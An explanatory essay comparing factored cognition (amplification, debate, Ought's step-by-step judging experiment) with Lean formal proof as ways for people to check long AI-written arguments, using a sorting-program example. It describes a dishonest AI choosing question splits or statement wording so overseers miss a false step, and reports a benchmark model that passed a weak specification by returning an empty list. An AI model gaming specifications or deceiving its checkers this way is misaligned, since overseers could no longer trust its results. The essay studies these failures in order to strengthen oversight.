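# What still has to be trusted when reasoning is broken into checked steps

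## Factored cognition and formal proof as ways of checking reasoning step by step

Factored cognition and formal proof are ways of checking a long piece of reasoning one step at a time, so nobody has to take in all of it. In factored cognition, people or AI models judge small questions in ordinary language, while in formal proof a computer program checks every inference in a formal language.

Factored cognition and formal proof both bear on a practical problem with AI. Suppose a model gives its user an argument a thousand pages long. The user cannot read all of it, may not know the field, and does not trust the model, which might have made a mistake on page 700 or might be steering towards a false conclusion. The user also cannot judge the conclusion directly, which is why they asked the model. They can cut the argument into pieces small enough to check, but they then need to know how far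 checking the pieces justifies trusting the whole argument.

### A question split into smaller ones

*Factored Cognition*, a project page by the non-profit research organisation Ought, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and may hand up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. The copies are as able and as motivated as she is and also have 15 minutes each, but they run so fast that she sees their answers at once. Each copy can then have 100 assistants of its own. Two levels of this make 10,100 assistants and about 2,500 hours of work, although nobody works for more than 15 minutes or sees more than a small part of the problem. Ought asks which problems people could and could not solve this way.

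A very small example comes from *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning*, a 2023 paper on language models. It concerns Scooby Doo, a cartoon dog:

- Would Scooby Doo fit in a kangaroo's pouch? *No.*
  - What type of animal is Scooby Doo? *A Great Dane.*
  - How big is an average Great Dane? *An adult male stands 32 to 36 inches at the shoulder and weighs 120 to 200 pounds.*
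  - How big is an average kangaroo pouch? *About 12 inches deep and 8 inches wide, with an opening of about 5 inches.*

The root question, at the top, is the one the user wants answered. Each question and its answer form a node, and nodes with no sub-questions are leaves. A judge, either a person or another model, decides whether a step is acceptable. The judge of the last leaf sees one question about pouches and one answer, and doesn't need to know that there is a dog in the story. The judge of the top step sees the root question and the three sub-answers, and decides whether "no" follows from them, taking the 12 inches as given.

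Somebody also had to decide to ask about sizes and not, say, about how far a pouch stretches. Deciding how to split a question into sub-questions is a decomposition choice. The judges of the leaves cannot object to this choice, because each sees only a question that was asked. The judge of the top step could notice that a question is missing, but would have to think of it unprompted. The leaves are also not quite independent. The question about Great Danes relies on the answer to the previous question, and a judge who sees only the Great Dane's measurements cannot tell whether the breed was wrong.

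One reason to accept these blind spots is that a tree of small questions gives overseers reasoning steps to inspect. Ought contrasts systems supervised in this way with systems whose overseers look only at final results. Isolating the sub-questions can also be an advantage. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* includes a method in which the model answers each sub-question in a separate context, so that biased wording in the original question cannot influence those answers.

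Amplification, one of two proposals for training AI that use the idea, gives a human some helpers. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) have the human work on a hard question by asking copies of the model one sub-question at a time, then combining the answers after a few rounds. The model then learns to predict what this team would answer, which makes it a slightly better helper the next time. Their example is a comparison of two designs for a public transit system. The human might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits again into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city and so on. Combining the answers takes value judgements that the factual answers to the smallest sub-questions don't settle, such as how to weigh costs now against costs in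 thirty years.

In the other proposal, debate, two models argue against each other before a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, want the judge to settle one contested point and leave the rest of the tree unread. In their example, one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (about a million). The judge cannot count them, so Alice must also state how many lie in each half of the range. These two figures must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, names the half he disputes, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, so the judge needs only to check 20 additions and test whether that number is prime.

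One path through the tree is good evidence about the rest only if Bob can find the false branch. Irving and colleagues call the central assumption of their proposal "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat it as an empirical matter. It can fail when an argument is obfuscated, meaning that it supports a false conclusion but is split so that nobody can feasibly find the faulty step.

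Both proposals use the tree to train the model. After training, the amplified model answers directly and the debaters can skip the debate. But a user who wants to check a particular answer needs the tree or debate for that answer, and this use of factored cognition is the one comparable to formal proof.

### A theorem that a program checks

Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to a single inference. They agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but disagree about whether it follows that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see from the form of the sentences that it does. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about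 this, which is reasonable, since a human who doesn't understand the words may miss a trick in them. But when the form of the sentences is enough to settle whether an inference is valid, a program can judge it.

This is an old hope. Al Wardani, Chaudhuri and Miller, in *About Trust and Proof*, trace it back to Leibniz, who in 1666 imagined a symbolic language in which two people could settle a dispute by calculation. Its modern form is the proof assistant, software in which people or AI systems write theorems and proofs so that a program can check them. Lean is one of these, and its users have built up a large shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. A complete piece of Lean can be very short:

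```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k
theorem double_isEven (m : Nat) : IsEven (m + m) :=
  ⟨m, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number *n* as even if there is some *k* with *n* = *k* + *k*. The next line, up to `:=`, is the formal statement, the top-level theorem written in Lean. The theorem is that *m* + *m* is even for every natural number *m*. The last line, the proof, uses *m* as the required *k*, and `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves the remaining equation, *m* + *m* = *m* + *m*.

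Lean's kernel, which is deliberately small, accepts or rejects each inference. Much larger programs translate what the user typed into the kernel's language and help search for proofs. According to *Trust*, a guide to what Lean users rely on, the search programs don't need to be trusted, because the kernel still checks whatever they find. The same is true of an AI that writes the last line, even if it guesses, copies or fails thousands of times first.

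A proof may also use axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The theorem above uses none, but ordinary mathematics in Lean often uses three standard ones, including the axiom that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. Anyone can declare more, and the kernel cannot check whether an axiom is true. The *Axioms* chapter of the Lean Language Reference declares a false axiom in one line and uses it in the next to prove that 2 = 5. Lean has a command that lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. The list also shows whether the writer has filled any gaps with the placeholder `sorry`. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) notes that in large projects, covering a missing argument with a custom axiom does not remove the need to prove it.

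The kernel also doesn't check that the definition of "even" matches what people mean by the word. If the end of the definition is changed from `n = k + k` to `n = k`, every number counts as even, since every number equals some number. With a small adjustment to the proof, the kernel accepts the theorem again, although the line that holds the formal statement hasn't changed. So the user also has to read every definition that the statement uses, directly or through other definitions. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) turns this into a procedure that collects the definitions mentioned in the statement, then the ones those mention, and continues until it finds nothing new. It leaves out whatever occurs only inside the proof of a theorem, because the kernel has already checked that. It takes Mathlib and Lean's standard library as trusted, which shortens the reading list considerably, but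 the user still depends on them. Familiar notation in these libraries can have an unexpected meaning. Division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, so 3/2 = 1 is a theorem, and Yanahama and Sannai warn that an AI can end up using this division when it leaves out the note that the numbers are meant as fractions.

A formal statement is faithful if it means the same thing as its ordinary-language original. In the project behind *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026), an AI system wrote all of the Lean proofs under a mathematician's direction, and the mathematician's part of the checking was to judge whether the formal statements were faithful.

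### Who judges, who splits, and what is left to read

| | Factored cognition | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides that a step is good | A judge, human or model, who sees that step and little else | The kernel, by fixed rules |
| Who chooses the steps | Whoever splits the questions: the human in amplification, the debaters in debate | Whoever writes the proof, which can be an AI that nobody trusts |
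| What the user must read | The root question and its answer, and then the splits and judgements, unless the user trusts those who made them | The formal statement, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms |

The two methods differ in what happens when the steps are chosen badly. If an AI splits a formal proof badly, or dishonestly, it leaves a gap and the kernel rejects the proof. A bad split of an ordinary question may leave no visible gap. In the transit tree, every answer can be correct and the recommendation still wrong if nobody asks about disruption to the city. Judges also make mistakes, which matters more as the number of nodes grows.

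*EconCSLib* (2026), which presents an AI-written Lean library for research in economics and computation, says that if the statements and definitions are right, no human needs to check the formal proof, even if it runs to hundreds of thousands of lines. Trust in the result therefore depends heavily on the statements and definitions. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) says that if no human has ever looked at the definitions, it is debatable whether anyone can trust the results, and that having an AI review them means trusting the AI reviewer.

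The Lean Language Reference lists what a user must still trust after a proof passes the strictest checks it describes. Its chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* treats AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious. In its procedure for high-risk cases, the user writes the formal statement in a separate trusted file. A tool then builds the AI's proof in isolation, confirms that it proves that exact statement, and checks it with the kernel, an independently written checker, or both. The user must still trust that Lean's logic is sound, that the tool and the isolation work, that no single bug affects all the checkers in use, and that the statement in the trusted file means what it appears to mean.

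People disagree about which of these items is most worrying. *EconCSLib* emphasizes the statement and the definitions. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a hostile critique of automated proof, emphasizes the software, arguing that machine checking only shifts trust to complicated programs that automated bug-hunters can already break. An account of what still has to be trusted must include both concerns.

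Comparing the two methods suggests where each still requires trust, though only actual cases can test this. Formal proof moves trust mostly from the steps to the formal statement and the definitions behind it. Factored cognition still requires trust throughout the tree, because any node or decomposition choice can be unreliable.

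## One sorting program checked in both ways

Suppose a user asks an AI for a program that sorts lists of whole numbers, and the AI provides one with an argument that it is correct. A correct sort puts the numbers in ascending order and keeps all of them, so a number that occurs twice in the input occurs twice in the output. The user can test the program on only a few lists, so the argument has to cover the rest. The argument could be a Lean proof or a tree of ordinary questions, and the same mistakes have different consequences in each.

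### The argument as a Lean proof

Here is a formal statement that requires only ascending output, with a program that satisfies it:

```lean
def Ascending (l : List Nat) : Prop := l.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
def sort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []
theorem sort_correct (l : List Nat) : Ascending (sort l) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a list as ascending if each item is less than or equal to every item after it. The program on the second line ignores its input and returns the empty list. No two items of an empty list are in the wrong order, so the theorem is true and the kernel accepts the proof. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem of unfaithful specifications with the same example. Its test set includes 182 cases in which a specification in Dafny, another language with built-in proof checking, does not match the requirement, and the program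 passes verification in every one.

Models also find such loopholes when nobody has planted them. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, had language models write programs and proofs to fit given formal specifications. The main condition in one specification, for a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, was that a number is in the output if and only if it is in the input and occurs exactly once in the output. An empty output meets this condition, because both sides of the "if and only if" are then false for every number. A model wrote a program that returned the empty list and gave a valid proof. A comment in the file showed the correct output for a sample list, but the kernel does not check comments.

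The obvious repair to the sorting theorem is to add that the output has the same items as the input:

```lean
def SameItems (l m : List Nat) : Prop := ∀ x, x ∈ l ↔ x ∈ m
```

Now a number must be in one list exactly when it is in the other, so the empty-list program fails on every list except the empty one. But this definition ignores how many times a number appears. It counts [2, 2, 1] and [1, 2] as having the same items, so a program that drops repeats passes. *Case Study*, a chapter on sorting in the tutorial for the programming language F\*, starts with this definition and calls it "intentionally a bit weak". A later exercise replaces it with one based on counts. In Lean, the change is from `x ∈ l ↔ x ∈ m` to `l.count x = m.count x`. As with the faulty definition of "even", the line with the theorem stays the same.

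Suppose now that the statement is right and the program is quicksort. It takes the first number as a pivot, puts the smaller numbers in one list and the rest in another, sorts each list the same way, and joins them with the pivot in between. The AI's proof relies on a lemma that two ascending lists always join into an ascending list. The lemma is false, since [1, 3] and [2] join into [1, 3, 2], so it has no valid proof. The user doesn't have to look at it, because the kernel rejects any proof the AI writes for it, and if the AI leaves a gap, the list of axioms shows it.

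The AI may also introduce its own definitions inside the proof. To repair the lemma, it could define `Below l m` to mean that every item of `l` is at most every item of `m`, and prove that two ascending lists join correctly when `Below` holds for them. The user doesn't need to read this definition either, because the theorem doesn't contain `Below`. If the AI gets the definition wrong and `Below` holds for any two lists, the lemma is false again and the proof fails. If the definition is too strict, the AI can't show that quicksort's two parts satisfy it, and the proof also fails. If the definition is odd but good enough, the proof goes through and the theorem is still true. `Below` is only an abbreviation, so anyone could write it out in full throughout the proof without changing the theorem. The theorem does contain `SameItems`, and writing that out in full shows the user what the AI has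 actually proved, which may be a claim about sets.

A weak helper also matters less than a weak theorem because a proof step fails if the helper it uses is too weak. The F\* tutorial at first proves only that the function that splits the list returns two parts that together are as long as the original. This is enough to show that the program eventually stops, but not that its output is ascending, so the tutorial has to add a lemma with the missing facts before the main proof works. No later step uses the top-level theorem, so nothing fails if it is too weak.

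The program, `sort`, occurs in the theorem, so strictly it is one of the definitions behind the statement. But the user can skip reading it if the rest of the statement covers everything they want from the program. They only have to make sure that the `sort` in the theorem is the program they are going to run.

### The argument as a tree of questions

In the factored version, the AI's argument for quicksort might look like this:

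- Does the program sort every list of numbers? *Yes.*
  - Is the output always in ascending order? *Yes.*
    - If you join two ascending lists, is the result always ascending? *Yes.*
  - Does the output always have the same items as the input? *Yes.*

The answer about joining lists repeats the false lemma. A judge may well accept it after thinking of [1, 2] and [3, 4], but will reject it after thinking of [1, 3] and [2]. If the judge wrongly accepts it, no program will stop the argument.

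The question about items has the same ambiguity between sets and counts. Suppose a program turns [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2]. The judge of that leaf may take "the same items" to mean that every item in either list is also in the other, and accept the answer. The judge of the top step may assume that "the same items" includes repeats, and conclude that the program sorts. Each judge is correct on their own reading. This can't happen in Lean, where `SameItems` has a single definition and the kernel applies it wherever the name occurs. The definition may still be wrong, but the user can find the error in one place.

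The AI can get the empty-list program accepted just by leaving out the question about items. Its answer about order is true, because the output is always in ascending order. Only the judge of the top step could notice the missing question.

A bad decomposition choice therefore has very different consequences in the two methods. In Lean, the AI has to try again. Bursuc and colleagues sent the error messages back to the model after each failure and allowed five attempts on most tasks. Formal checkers also reject some correct steps. In the F\* tutorial, writing the comparison with the pivot in a different but equivalent way stops the automated solver from proving a correct step. This wastes the author's time, but it doesn't lead anyone to believe something false. In the factored tree, a bad choice can let a false answer reach the root, so that the user believes a program that returns nothing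 can sort.

Not every error does this. Quicksort sorts correctly even if the AI defends it with a false claim about joining lists. But the user can't tell from the tree which errors are harmless.

Factored cognition has an advantage at the top of the tree. The root question stays in the user's words, so nobody has to translate it, and the judge of the top step can use everything they know about sorting. Someone who asks for a sorted list of expenses and gets an empty page will see at once that something is wrong, even if they never thought to require that the expenses still be there. The kernel has no such knowledge. *Insertion Sort* (2026), a textbook chapter on proving a sorting program correct, says that nobody can prove a specification right, because it has to match an informal requirement in someone's mind. It quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal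 to the formal by formal means." The chapter suggests stating the specification in two different ways and proving them equivalent. This would catch a mistake in one definition of ascending order, but not the missing requirement about items, since two correct definitions of ascending order both accept the empty list.

### How the chances of error add up

The benefit to a user of reading a short statement instead of relying on a long tree depends on how many places can contain an error and how often an error goes undetected. As an illustration, suppose that each item has the same chance *p* of containing an undetected error, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* items contains such an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

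| What the user relies on | Chance of an undetected error in each | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 nodes | 1% | 87% |
| 8 items in a formal statement | 1% | 8% |
| 8 items in a formal statement | 10% | 57% |
| 8 items in a formal statement | 22.2% | 87% |

At equal error rates per item and per node, the formal statement is far safer than the tree. It loses this advantage only when each item is about as risky as 25 nodes together. To bring the tree's figure down to 8%, the judges would have to let an error through at about one node in 2,500. Some errors are harmless, so the chance that the conclusion is false is lower than 87%. The figures for the formal statement leave out the risk of errors in the kernel and the other software.

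An item in a formal statement is probably harder to judge than a node. Many users can't read Lean well, and missing requirements are hard to see in any language. In a sample of specifications that models had satisfied, Bursuc and colleagues found that roughly 9% were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. With eight items in each specification, an error rate of about 3% per item would produce the same total. The rate among all their specifications may well have been lower, because weak ones are easier for models to satisfy.

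Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about handing AI safety research over to AI, points out that AI research agents share weights, training processes and data, that their outputs share assumptions and methods, and that human researchers share biases. The same goes for the judges of a tree. If one copy of a model interprets "the same items" as "the same set", the other copies probably do too.

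When judges share errors, the chance of at least one error falls, because the errors occur together. If all 200 judges were always right or wrong at the same time, that chance would be 1%. But shared errors also undermine the best remedy, which is to have three judges vote on every node. If the judges were independent, voting would reduce the chance of error from 1% to about 0.03% per node and from 87% to about 6% for the whole tree, which is lower than the 8% for the formal statement. Voting doesn't help if the three judges share a misreading, or if nobody asked the relevant question.

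The errors considered so far have been accidental. An AI that wants a false conclusion accepted will look for the place where the judges are weakest and put the error there, and since it may also choose how to split the questions, it can create such a place. The average error rate is then of little use. The user needs to know how often a judge misses the most deceptive mistake the AI can come up with, and it doesn't help that the other 199 nodes are fine. Ought's experiment with human judges measured how often people miss a flawed step. In a Lean proof, the AI gains nothing by hiding an error among the steps unless it has found a bug in the software, so the remaining place for an error is the statement being proved.

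### Who wrote the statement

A user who writes the statement and the definitions behind it can still get them wrong. The user may forget about repeats or misunderstand some Lean notation, and the AI may exploit the mistake, as the model did when it returned the empty list. But the user doesn't have to trust the AI about what the statement means. The strictest procedure in the Lean Language Reference depends on the user having written the statement and definitions. It confirms that the AI has proved the statement in the user's file, which gives little assurance if the AI also wrote that file.

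If the AI wrote the statement, the user has to trust the AI wherever they can't check the statement's wording. Even an honest AI makes mistakes here. *VerusEval* (2026) describes an AI-written specification for a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. The specification requires the right length but not that the result come from the collection, so for a collection of [1, 2] and [3], it allows the answer [9]. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) warns that seeing faulty code can mislead a model into specifying what the code does instead of what the user wanted. If the model sees a program that drops repeats, it might define "the same items" in terms of sets, and the proof would then succeed when it should fail.

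A dishonest AI has even more opportunity to mislead the user, because it can pick the wording they are most likely to misread. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, whatever it means, and that a Lean user can even override the standard definition of the natural numbers. The name `Ascending` doesn't guarantee that its definition describes ascending order either.

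If another model checks the statement, that model has to be trusted instead. Amster and colleagues showed a model the requirement and the Dafny specification and asked whether they matched. It missed a quarter of the mismatches made by altering the requirement, even though the alterations weren't chosen to fool it. A stronger model did much better, averaging at least 91% across matching and mismatching pairs in each of the four formal languages they tested. Often the AI drafts the statement and the user corrects it. How much the user still has to trust the AI then depends on whether the user understands each line well enough to have written it.

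### Reading the short end

The AI researcher Brando Miranda thinks that people should accept this division of labour and concentrate on reading the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. His April blog post, *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026), responds to his colleagues' worry that models write faster than anyone can read, so people skim and become confident about things they don't understand. He replies that this treats checking as a single task, when in mathematics it has two very unequal parts. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes hundreds of pages, but the theorem is short. If the proof is in Lean, the kernel can check those pages, and a person only has to check that the Lean statement expresses the theorem.

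Miranda considers a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof at all, and he accepts that shallow reading is still a danger when there is less to read. In an addendum about a geometry conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026, he argues that informal expert review won't keep up as models' arguments become harder to follow.

The sorting example mostly supports Miranda. The F\* tutorial needs three lemmas and an induction to prove that quicksort works, but little more than definitions of ascending order and "the same items" to state it. The errors that the kernel lets through are also in the part that Miranda tells people to read. But specifications for larger software can also be long. And Miranda goes much further than mathematics, suggesting that a rich enough formal language could express most of what people care about, including love. Sorting is weak evidence for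 that, since even defining "the same items" took two attempts.

A theorem's short statement can also mislead in a less obvious way. In *Formal proofs are not just deduction steps*, a 2016 post about proof assistants on his blog Mathematics and Computation, the mathematician Andrej Bauer objects to treating mathematics as only theorems and deductions, with definitions as mere abbreviations. He observes that mathematicians often prove that something exists by constructing an example, then go on to use that particular example. Strictly, they can't, because the theorem records only that some example exists and the construction stays hidden inside the proof.

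The same thing can happen with the sorting program. Suppose the AI proves that for every list there is an ascending list with the same number of each item. This theorem is true, and its definitions are right. The AI may even have used its sorting program in the proof. But the theorem doesn't mention the program, and it would still be true if the program the user runs always returned the empty list. Someone who follows Miranda's advice can catch this only if they ask what the theorem is about, as well as whether it correctly translates an English sentence.

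Bauer notes that if a program proposes an object and the kernel confirms that it has the required property, it doesn't matter where the object came from, so he isn't arguing against kernels. His other complaint is that traditional logic hides computation behind equations, although a computation is a process that leads from inputs to outputs. For example, a sorting program that tries every possible order of the list until it reaches an ascending one satisfies the full sorting theorem, counts included, but a list of 20 numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orders. A user who needs the program to finish in a reasonable time has to put the running time into the statement too, which means more definitions to read.

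## Ought's experiment with arguments judged one step at a time

Whether a judge catches the false lemma about joining lists depends on which lists the judge happens to think of. In January 2020 Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues), an early attempt to measure how well people do at this kind of task. Each judge saw one step of an argument about a film review by the American critic Roger Ebert, but not the review or the other steps.

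### Building and judging the trees

For each argument, an expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The experts were Ought employees, and their expertise came mainly from having read the review. The claim had to be at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false, and the expert's opinion counted as the right answer. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, out of sub-claims and short quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine each step using only more quotes.

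This produced a claim tree, with a root claim in place of a root question. Ought prepared three versions of each tree. At depth 0, the judge saw only the root claim. At depth 1, the judge saw the root claim with quotes for and against it. Depth 2 added sub-claims between the root claim and the quotes. Some judges estimated how likely the root claim was if all the sub-claims were true, and others estimated how likely a sub-claim was given its quotes.

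At least four people judged each step, each giving a probability from 0% to 100%. To combine their judgements, Ought took the value at a chosen percentile and accepted the step if that value was above a chosen threshold. For example, if four judges give 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails at a threshold of 50%. Ought rejected the whole claim if any step failed.

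Ought made 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had enough judgements. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. The depth-2 versions had 207 steps, about four per tree, and received 1,552 judgements. All three depths together received 2,722 judgements.

### How well the judges did

The judges couldn't tell true claims from false ones without evidence. When they had to guess from the root claim alone, they were right about 20 of the 51. With quotes and sub-claims to go on, they did better:

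| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision (share of accepted claims that were true) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall (share of true claims that the judges accepted) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy (share of all claims classified correctly) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, two more than the 49 Ought says it analysed, but this makes little difference here.

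Ought cared most about precision. It chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with a precision above 80%, so letting through one false claim in 25 is less impressive than it sounds. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision at depth 2 falls to 0.60. With the median and a threshold of 75%, it is also 0.60, and recall drops to 0.25. Accepting every claim unread would have given a precision of 0.49. The sample of accepted claims is also tiny. A precision of 0.91 means that 10 of the 11 accepted claims were true, and accepting one more false claim would have lowered it to 0.83. Ought acknowledges that the results don't show that depth 2 works better than depth 1, and some depth-2 judges had more text to go on than the depth-1 judges did.

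The best settings for depth 2 were the 1st percentile of the judgements and a threshold of 23%. With seven or eight judgements per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest one, so a single sceptical judge could cause a step to be rejected. Averaging would have let more false claims through, because the judges were too generous. Their mean judgement was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert believed the claim to be false. They also disagreed widely about the same step, and no false claim seemed false to all of them, though some true claims convinced nearly everyone.

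But the judges' vetoes also led them to reject 14 of the 24 true claims. If every step of a sound tree had the same, independent chance of being wrongly vetoed, that chance would be just under 20%, and a sound tree of 20 steps would survive less than 2% of the time. Ought hoped that deeper trees would work better. They might if the steps became much easier to judge, but at this rate of wrongful vetoes, judges would reject almost every claim, true or false.

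### Where the errors arose

Ought then went through the misjudged trees one by one, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted 9 false claims that the judges had accepted and 12 true claims that they had rejected. (The precision and accuracy it gives for these settings fit 8 false claims, so one of the figures is slightly off.) Many trees went wrong for more than one reason. Grouped by where they arose, the reasons were:

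| Where the error arose | False claims accepted (9) | True claims rejected (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the steps | Step too complex: 8; missing evidence overlooked: 8 | |
| Building the tree | Poorly chosen rebuttals: 2 | Mistakes in claims, sub-claims or quotes: 8 |
| Fitting the review into short quotes | Ambiguous or figurative evidence: 3 | Ambiguous or indirect evidence: 6 |
| Choosing the root claim | Not clearly false: 3 | Not clearly true: 5 |

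Seven of the nine accepted false claims had both an overly complex step and missing evidence that the judges overlooked, so the two main causes are hard to separate. One example shows how they go together. The root claim, slightly simplified, was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world even though China had banned the film. The expert supported it with four sub-claims:

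- The reviewer stresses the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
- The reviewer stresses its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes how politically charged its reception was.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading in spite of the ban.

The root claim can be false even if all four sub-claims are true, though someone reading quickly will think it follows from them. The fourth sub-claim is about the film, while the root claim is about the film's political statement. The reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. Of the judges, only those of the top step could have spotted the gap, and they missed it. The second expert couldn't point it out, because no quote from the review can show that something is missing from it.

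The judges made an error in a node by accepting a step that doesn't hold. The expert also chose a bad decomposition, which left out the one sub-claim that mattered. If someone could define "glad" formally in Lean, the kernel would have rejected the step.

In another tree, the judges had little chance of getting the answer right. The false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotes call the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. One of them is a college graduate, but clues like this are scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal was limited to 200. Ought describes the pattern as a claim that is more than 60% likely given the quote alone but less than 10% likely given the whole review. A judge who accepts such a step is reasoning correctly from what they can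 see, so a better judge wouldn't help.

Mistakes by the people who built the trees played a larger role in the rejection of true claims, contributing substantially in 8 of the 12 cases. Some sub-claims, for example, were more specific than necessary, which gave the judges more to doubt. Other reviews were hard to break into short quotes. A critic may never call a film avant-garde but spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make it so, and no short quote conveys the effect of the whole passage.

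Ought suggested letting the second expert object in words and breaking the complex steps into smaller ones, but had not yet tested either. It also listed reasons not to generalize from the results. The experts picked claims that suited depth-2 trees, some participants judged several steps of the same tree, and the instructions changed slightly during the experiment.

### Models as judges of isolated steps

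Researchers have since run similar tests with language models as the judges, mostly on mathematics, where it is clearer whether a step is right. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had models check solutions to school and competition problems. A model first identified which earlier steps each step relied on, then judged the step while seeing only those. Its accuracy at identifying errors was 6 to 16 percentage points higher than when it saw the whole solution up to that point. Seeing less probably helped because models are easily distracted by irrelevant text. Accuracy was lower with isolation in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* (2023), where a model got 81.8% of questions right with separate contexts and 86.0% when it reasoned in one go. But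 that model was answering questions, which may take more context than checking a step.

A judge who takes the premises as given will pass a step that follows correctly from a false premise. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error. They find these errors by tracing the links between steps, so that an error in one step also counts against every step that depends on it. This works only if the links are right, because a good step can look unsupported if the model overlooks one of its premises.

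The closest recent counterpart to Ought's experiment is the method in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). A model rewrites an ordinary mathematical proof as a series of self-contained blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument connecting them. The model then judges each block separately, assuming that the blocks it relies on are correct. In another call, the model decides which objections are serious. The procedure can run several times, and one serious objection in any run is enough to reject the proof, much like a single sceptic's veto in Ought's 2020 experiment.

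One of their examples resembles the one about the film that China banned. A proof for an olympiad problem showed that a certain set can't contain both a number and its negative, but later treated this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The rewriting put the earlier result next to the argument that misused it, and the model found the error.

Barkallah and colleagues had a model judge 200 AI-written proofs for competition problems block by block, and in eight runs it found about 90% of the faulty steps. The model found about as many when it read whole proofs, but judging by blocks produced 28% fewer false alarms per proof. Both methods did much worse on research mathematics. In 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error, they missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight runs. The researchers also tested a stronger model on 16 AI-written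 research proofs that mathematicians had refereed. In a single run, it found 66% of the errors when it judged by blocks and 54% when it read whole proofs. About three quarters of its objections were right with either method.

Models can judge isolated steps, and isolation often helps them, but they still miss many errors in difficult material. Their performance also depends on what they are shown. When Barkallah and colleagues had the model grade the original steps one at a time, without rewriting them as blocks, the balance between errors caught and false alarms was worse. But the model may change the proof while rewriting it, and the judges then approve or reject a different proof from the user's. Comparing the new version with the original improves the results, but a model does the comparing, so the user has to trust that comparison too.

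### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how far voting can suppress occasional, unrelated mistakes. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Language models that tried to write out all the moves by themselves had failed beyond five or six disks.

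Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a rule in two parts:

- If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone.

The model answered with the next move and the resulting position, which went to the next call. At an error rate of about 1 in 1,000, which was typical for answers of normal length, a million moves would contain about 1,000 errors. So for every move, the system kept asking until one answer had three more votes than any other. Suppose that each vote is wrong with probability *e*, that all wrong votes agree, and that votes are independent. The chance that the wrong answer is the first to lead by *k* votes is then

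*eᵏ* / (*eᵏ* + (1 − *e*)*ᵏ*).

For *e* = 0.001 and *k* = 3, this is about one in a billion, so the chance of any error in a million moves is about 0.1%. The actual run had none. The same procedure would reduce the chance of an undetected error in the 200-node tree from 87% to about 0.02%, again if the errors were independent.

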